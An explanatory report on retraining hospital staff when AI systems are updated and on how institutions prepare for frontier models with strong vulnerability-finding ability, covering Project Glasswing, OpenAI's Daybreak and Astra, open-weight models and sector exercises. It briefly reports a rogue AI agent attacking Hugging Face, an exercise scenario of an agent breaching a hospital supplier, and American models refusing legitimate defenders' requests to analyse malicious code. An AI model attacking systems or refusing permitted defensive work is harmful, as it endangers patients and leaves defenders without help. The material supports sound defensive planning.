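Researchers trained pairs of models to predict reoffending, bad debts and deaths in hospital, using 200 examples for the first model in each pair and 5,000 for the second. The second was always better overall, but compatibility, the share of the first model's correct predictions that the second also got right, ranged from 76% down to 40%. The lowest figure was for predicting deaths. Going from 200 examples to 5,000 is a bigger change than most updates to a working product, so real updates may introduce fewer new errors.

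Developers can reduce the problem by adding a penalty during training for errors on cases that the old model got right. A heavier penalty makes the update more compatible but may make it less accurate. In the experiments, the first gains in compatibility reduced accuracy only a little, but further gains reduced it more. If the loss of accuracy would be too great, Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* recommends explaining to users how the model has changed. A hospital can therefore ask its supplier for a list of new errors as well as the new accuracy figure.

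For a very accurate system, the compatibility score can be misleadingly high. Suppose the old alert is right about 1,900 of 2,000 stored patients and the new one about 1,940. Of the new one's 60 errors, 50 concern patients whom the old one got right. The new alert is therefore right about 1,850 of the old one's 1,900 correct cases, which gives a compatibility score of 97.4%, even though five out of six of its errors are ones the nurses have never seen. If all 60 errors were new, the score would still be 96.8%. The hospital should therefore also calculate what share of the errors are new.

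Language models make such comparisons harder because their answers vary by chance, and Fosset and colleagues think evaluators need different methods for them than for risk scores. Suppose an assistant leaves an allergy out of its summary in 2 of 100 runs before an update and in 6 of 100 after it. That difference could easily be chance. The same rates in two sets of 500 runs, with 10 omissions before and 30 after, would be hard to dismiss as chance.

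Stringham and colleagues' results suggest how quickly lessons about a language model can go out of date. GPT-3.5 was weak on five topics in school mathematics, while GPT-4o was weak on only one. Someone who had learned to distrust GPT-3.5 on those five topics would have been wrong about at least four of them after moving to GPT-4o, and might have rejected good answers. But the study compared the two models and did not follow people as they switched, so it can't show how long they would have taken to adjust.

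### How much retraining an update needs

The hospital can begin by running both versions on the same stored patient records and reading through the cases the new version gets wrong and the old one got right. Clinicians then look for a pattern. If 40 of the 50 new errors concern patients who have just had surgery, trainers can teach that pattern, but they have no simple lesson to teach if the errors seem unrelated.

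The rules below are based on the FAA's test for pilots' handouts, which is to consider what happens if people forget the information, and on Bansal and colleagues' point about new errors. A hospital should adjust the rules as it gains experience.

| What the update changes | What staff need | Example on a ward |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that could cause harm if nobody read about it | A notice | The alert has a new icon, or now catches some patients it used to miss |
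| The alert fails on a new kind of patient, whom nurses can recognise, and another check would catch their mistakes in time | A practice session with the new errors, followed by a short test | The alert is less reliable after surgery, but surgeons examine these patients every few hours |
| A mistake could reach the patient, the new errors have no clear pattern, or the screen or the AI's role has changed | A new joint test before the update goes live, then training | The supplier replaces the model, or the alert starts recommending treatment |

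The most demanding change in an update determines what staff need, as in the FAA's method. If the supplier can't say what has changed, the hospital should plan for a joint test until its own comparison of the old and new versions shows that less is needed.

A regulator's category for a change, like a supplier's label, is a poor guide to whether staff need retraining. The FDA allows makers of medical software to agree in advance on which changes they may make later, under a *predetermined change control plan*. In Fosset and colleagues' sepsis example, engineers recalibrate the model, and the change counts as minor because it stays within the plan. Recalibration can still alter which patients trigger an alert, and nurses who have learned the old pattern need to know about any such change.

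The same example includes a seven-day silent test of the new version, which is long enough to reveal a broken data connection or a doubling of alerts. But with eight affected patients a day, the test couldn't reliably detect a fall in sensitivity from 75% to 70%. A hospital could run the new version silently beside the old one for a month and have clinicians examine every patient for whom the two versions give different results. This finds the new errors faster than judging all 400 patients a day.

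Someone also has to know which version of a system each piece of evidence comes from. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* examined 131 studies of commercial AI for eye images and found that only 35 of them, or 27%, reported the model's version. A hospital reading such a study often can't tell whether the results apply to the software it is about to install.

Several small updates can add up to a large one. If each of ten updates preserves 99% of what the previous version got right, and the losses fall on different cases, nearly 10% of the original correct outputs may have become wrong. Each update on its own would have seemed to need only a notice. The hospital should therefore compare each new version with the one its nurses trained on, as well as with the one it replaces.

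Hospitals should also introduce updates in stages, but going ward by ward can confuse nurses who work on several wards. A nurse might be able to trust a low score after surgery on Monday, but not on Tuesday in a ward using a different version. Wards that share staff should switch together, and the screen should show the version. The best time to switch is early on a weekday, when trainers and developers are at work, and the old version should be ready to restore.

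Staff also forget their training when nothing has changed, as the NRC recognised when AP1000 operators faced years between examination and operation. A short session every few months with a few planted errors would keep nurses practised at catching the alert's failures, and the hospital could use the scores to judge whether the interval is too long.

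## Preparing institutions for general-purpose models before release

A hospital can plan for a ward alert because it knows what the alert will predict and who will respond to it. A *general-purpose model*, such as the language model behind a chatbot or coding assistant, has no single use, so planners have no specific task to analyse in advance. Developers train the model first and then test it to find out what it can do.

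Institutions sometimes learn late what a general-purpose model can do. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* attributes the Claude Mythos Preview model's skill at finding security flaws directly to its general ability with complex software. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, might be critically good at hacking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed this on 1 September, after more tests, and promised to release the model soon. An institution that waited for the confirmation had little time to prepare.

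A hospital may also have to prepare for a model that it never buys. If criminals use such a model to break into its records system, nurses lose both the records and the ward alert. To prepare for this, the hospital needs to install security updates faster, check that it can restore its backups, and rehearse working on paper. Practice with the model would not help the nurses. The hospital's software suppliers have more to do, because they must find and fix the flaws in their software.

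### What the first users of Mythos Preview did

*Restricted early access* means giving selected institutions a model before others can use it, so they can prepare. Anthropic began doing this with Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, under the name Project Glasswing. Its eleven launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

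Eight weeks later the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect over 100 million people. An attack on a single hospital would not affect that many, but an attack on a company that supplies software to thousands of hospitals might.

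The partners mostly searched their own code for *vulnerabilities*, flaws that an attacker could use. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in about a month they found more than 10,000 of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries and protects internet traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. These are the companies' own figures, and outsiders cannot check most of them.

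Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Anyone can read and reuse such software, and its maintainers are often volunteers. The May figures below come from an Anthropic chart reproduced by The Decoder, and the November figures come from Anthropic's (2026) public dashboard. The November figures also include other Claude models.

| Open-source vulnerabilities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
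|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of unpatched flaws tripled from 1,499 to 4,458. Maintainers patched about 23 a week over those five months. At that rate, the remaining reports would take nearly four years to clear, even if no more arrived. This estimate is rough because many reports were recent, some were wrong, and Anthropic may have missed some patches.

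By May, several maintainers had told Anthropic that they were short of time, and some had asked it to report flaws more slowly. Companies that scanned their own code did better. Customers of an Anthropic scanning product that used a publicly available model patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic attributes this largely to the customers fixing their own software. Early access seems to help most when whoever finds a flaw can also fix it.

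### How much the head start achieved

Critics have questioned these results from the start. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained in June that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. The company withholds details so that attackers can't use them. For each finding it has reported or plans to report, it publishes a *hash*, a string of characters computed from the details. Outsiders can later use the hash to check that nobody changed the details, but not to check that the flaw was real or serious.

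The security company VulnCheck, in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), credits Anthropic with 442 CVEs (public identifiers for known vulnerabilities), or about 0.5% of those published this year. It counts only 217 findings as fixed, compared with Anthropic's 629. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, attributes the difference to VulnCheck's use of a narrower category in Anthropic's list of disclosures. Anthropic's figure includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report.

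Both sides' numbers should be read with caution. Anthropic's 94.2% rate of confirmed findings applies only to the 17% of candidates that outside firms reviewed, as Cornelißen points out, and it includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and advertises its products in the same post. Neither count includes flaws that Glasswing partners fixed quietly in their own software, which could be the programme's largest benefit.

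Attackers have exploited only two of the 442 vulnerabilities, according to VulnCheck, which treats this as evidence that the danger was exaggerated. That may be right, but a programme that fixed flaws before attackers found them would produce the same result. More worryingly, VulnCheck also reports that the number of findings marked as duplicates rose from 2 to more than 1,600 between September and November. Part of the jump may be due to a change in record-keeping. If it isn't, other people, possibly including criminals, are finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports are still pending.

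Cornelißen also cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of a set of findings high or critical, while maintainers gave only 51.3% of them those ratings. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low in severity and had yet to assess nine. Maintainers lose time on wrong reports that they could spend on real ones, so a developer that gives institutions a powerful scanner should also pay for people to check its findings. Anthropic employs six security firms to do this, but 3,225 of its 5,087 reports went to maintainers without that check, some because the maintainers had asked for everything.

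### Daybreak and the release of Astra

OpenAI's programme for defenders, Daybreak, is wider and has two tiers. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) recommends the lower tier, Daybreak Blue, for most defenders. This tier gives them general models with fewer automatic blocks on security work. Daybreak Red adds models specially trained to find flaws and build *exploits*, programs that take advantage of them. OpenAI verifies applicants' identities, monitors what they do and requires legal undertakings. Since 1 September individual members have also had to use hardware security keys.

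In OpenAI's own test of advanced requests, such as getting around a login, the specialised model GPT-5.6-Cyber complied with 95.0% of requests. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5%, and with 2.0% under Daybreak Blue, so the lower tier makes almost no difference for this kind of work. The refusals are partly deliberate, because many of these requests would be just as useful to a criminal. On another internal test, the specialised model did worse than Sol because it sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed vulnerability reports, which would not help an overworked maintainer.

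OpenAI split Astra's release in a similar way. The public would get the model with safeguards, and a small group of "alpha testers" would get its full hacking abilities before Daybreak Blue members did. Fortune (2026) reports that the group included the US government and others responsible for critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name the companies. In its announcement, OpenAI did not say how long the testers' head start was or measure what they had fixed. Most of the published results concern the model. For example, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to trick it into harmful hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

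November's announcement of GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model released first to a limited number of Daybreak Red customers, provides more evidence of defensive work. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) relays press reports that the model found at least 81 new vulnerabilities in Firefox. According to one report, it also built exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in Linux, all of which their owners had patched. Another described patches prepared for 948 *potential* issues and put the cost of the whole search at $1.2 million. That is about $1,270 per issue, which is cheap if most were real, but the two reports' descriptions of the 948 are not equivalent.

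### Who is left out

In July 2026 Hugging Face, the public library of AI models, needed to analyse data from an attack by an agent built on OpenAI technology. Leading American models refused requests for help because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* reports that Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme.

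Many institutions will be in Hugging Face's position, because nobody can predict every victim and vet them all in advance. The technology consultant Lukasz Olejnik told CNA that restricting legitimate defenders puts them at a disadvantage while attackers can still get capable models. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment firm Robert W. Baird, answered that developers should redesign access rather than remove the safeguards. Developers could, for example, set up an emergency route that gives a company under attack temporary access within an hour. A hospital can also ask its security supplier now which model the supplier would use to respond to an attack, and test that the model will read malicious code.

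Indirect access reduces the inequality. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes building the models into products that security companies already sell. A hospital with no security researchers could benefit from such a product if it can afford it and has someone to act on the findings.

Wider access increases the risk of *leakage*, in which an outsider obtains the model or a list of unfixed flaws. If each partner independently had a 0.5% chance of a leak each year (an invented rate), the chance of at least one leak in a year would be 1 − 0.995^50, or about 22%, with 50 partners and about 63% with 200. Security keys and monitoring lower each partner's risk, but Anthropic thinks a programme for hundreds of thousands of organisations will be needed, and a programme that large can't rely on every partner preventing leaks.

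Developers also choose who gets to prepare, and they have a commercial interest in the choice. Fortune describes sales to defenders as a critical revenue stream for OpenAI. OpenAI has argued, in a statement quoted by CyberScoop, that nobody should decide centrally who gets to defend themselves, but its staff still approve the applications. A public body could set the criteria and hear appeals, though a government may favour its own country's institutions. The US government once ordered the suspension of all access to Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* records that access later resumed for a set of US organisations with the government's approval. An institution whose defences rely on one restricted model therefore needs a plan for losing access to it.

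### Using the time before a capability spreads

Restricting access to a capability only delays its wider spread. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a 2024 paper by Jamie Bernardi and colleagues, argues that controls on which models developers build and release block good uses as well as bad ones, and will become harder to maintain as more developers can build the models. The paper recommends combining these controls with *adaptation*, which means reducing the harm a capability does once it has spread to a given extent.

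Bernardi and colleagues divide adaptation into measures that avoid harmful use, defend against it or remedy its effects. For example, police could help hospitals avoid some cyberattacks by catching criminals who sell hacking services. Suppliers defend against attacks by patching software, and a hospital remedies the damage by restoring its backups and using paper records to treat patients in the meantime. The division is useful because remedies work even if the attackers use a flaw that no scanner found.

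Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues in her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that society should build defences before a new AI capability becomes widely available. She calls the time between the first system with that capability and wide availability an *adaptation buffer*. This buffer exists because the first developer to reach a capability usually spends a great deal, and the cost of matching it then falls. Toner prefers this approach because stopping the spread for good would require increasingly intrusive control over computers and the people who use them.

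A buffer is long enough if organisations can finish patching their systems before it ends. Suppose a supplier needs two months to find and confirm the flaws in its hospital software and one month to patch them, and hospitals need another three months to install the patches, for a total of six months. A nine-month buffer would leave three months to spare. If the buffer were three months, attackers would get the capability just as the patches came out, and could use the patches to find flaws that hospitals hadn't fixed yet.

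Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI announced Astra's rating about five months after Glasswing began, so the lead over at least one rival was probably short. But Astra came with restrictions too, and the date when such a model becomes available without restrictions matters more to a hospital.

That will probably happen through *open-weight* models, which anyone can download, run and alter. Users can remove these models' safeguards, which the computer scientist Justin Cappos calls "effectively meaningless" in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average, though the gap may have changed since then. CBS News also reports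 that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, accepts that its strongest open-weight model, Kimi K3, trails the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI. But Moonshot claims that it did better than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch.

Neither Epoch AI's estimate nor Moonshot's comparison measures how far open models lag at hacking, and an average across many skills could overstate or understate that lag. A hospital would be prudent to plan for a lag of months rather than years.

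Over 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued in a July letter that open models also strengthen defence, since defenders need tools comparable to the attackers'. Hugging Face's experience supports this argument. But it works best where defenders can act as fast as attackers, and according to Anthropic's figures, maintainers fell behind even while the strongest models were restricted, a problem that more scanners would not have fixed.

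The case for using a buffer also varies with the danger. A software patch can take days, but developing and testing a vaccine usually takes far longer, so a few months' warning of a model that helps people make biological weapons would help much less. Delaying the release of the capability may be more useful in that case. Adaptation also depends on somebody announcing that the buffer has begun. If a developer had kept Mythos Preview for its own use, hospitals and their suppliers would have lost time to prepare without knowing it.

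### Exercises for a sector or a country

Institutions can use some of that time to practise together. In a *tabletop exercise*, participants talk through an invented emergency and decide what they would do. This is similar to a hospital discussing its own outage, except that the participants come from organisations that may never have worked together.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran the federal government's first exercise with industry on AI security incidents in June 2024. More than 50 specialists from government and companies met for four hours at a Microsoft site in Reston, Virginia, and worked through a cyber incident involving an AI system. A second exercise, held that September at Scale AI's headquarters in San Francisco, covered an incident in financial services.

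The exercises shaped CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, published in January 2025. It explains what information companies should share about an AI incident or vulnerability and what CISA does with it. Sharing is voluntary. The guidance is useful because a company that has never reported an AI incident may not know what an investigator needs. The playbook's publication doesn't show that companies now report faster, and CISA's public accounts of the exercises describe the discussions but don't measure anyone's performance.

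The events of 2026 suggest a harder scenario, in which an AI agent breaks into a software supplier used by 200 hospitals, the supplier's own AI tools refuse to examine the malicious code, and the developer whose model was involved hasn't yet noticed. The organisers could time how long the supplier takes to reach someone at the developer who can stop the agent, and how long it takes every hospital to hear about the attack. Participants should include a small hospital and a volunteer maintainer as well as the large companies that already have contacts with one another.

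There is little evidence that such exercises improve a later response, and most of it comes from other kinds of emergency. A 2017 review of health emergency exercises by Skryabina and colleagues found that they tended to improve participants' knowledge and confidence. Much less research examined how organisations then responded to a real emergency. One later study by members of the same group surveyed hospital staff who had responded to the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing and found that those who had taken part in exercises felt better prepared. Feeling prepared does not show that they treated patients better, and keener staff may have been more likely to attend an exercise.

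An exercise can also closely match a later disaster and still lead to too few changes. In July 2004 officials in Louisiana rehearsed their response to Hurricane Pam, a fictional storm that flooded New Orleans. Hurricane Katrina flooded the city 13 months later, and a committee of the US House of Representatives found that officials had only partly applied the lessons of the exercise. After Exercise Cygnus in 2016, British officials concluded that the country was not prepared for the extreme demands of a severe influenza pandemic. Many of the exercise's recommendations were still unfinished when COVID-19 arrived.

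In both cases, the exercise found serious problems but the follow-up failed. Every problem needs an owner, a deadline and a repeat test, as in a hospital's own rehearsal. Repairs that involve several organisations also need a budget. If a hospital takes five hours to hear about the attack in both the first and second exercises, the organisers know the new playbook hasn't fixed the delay.
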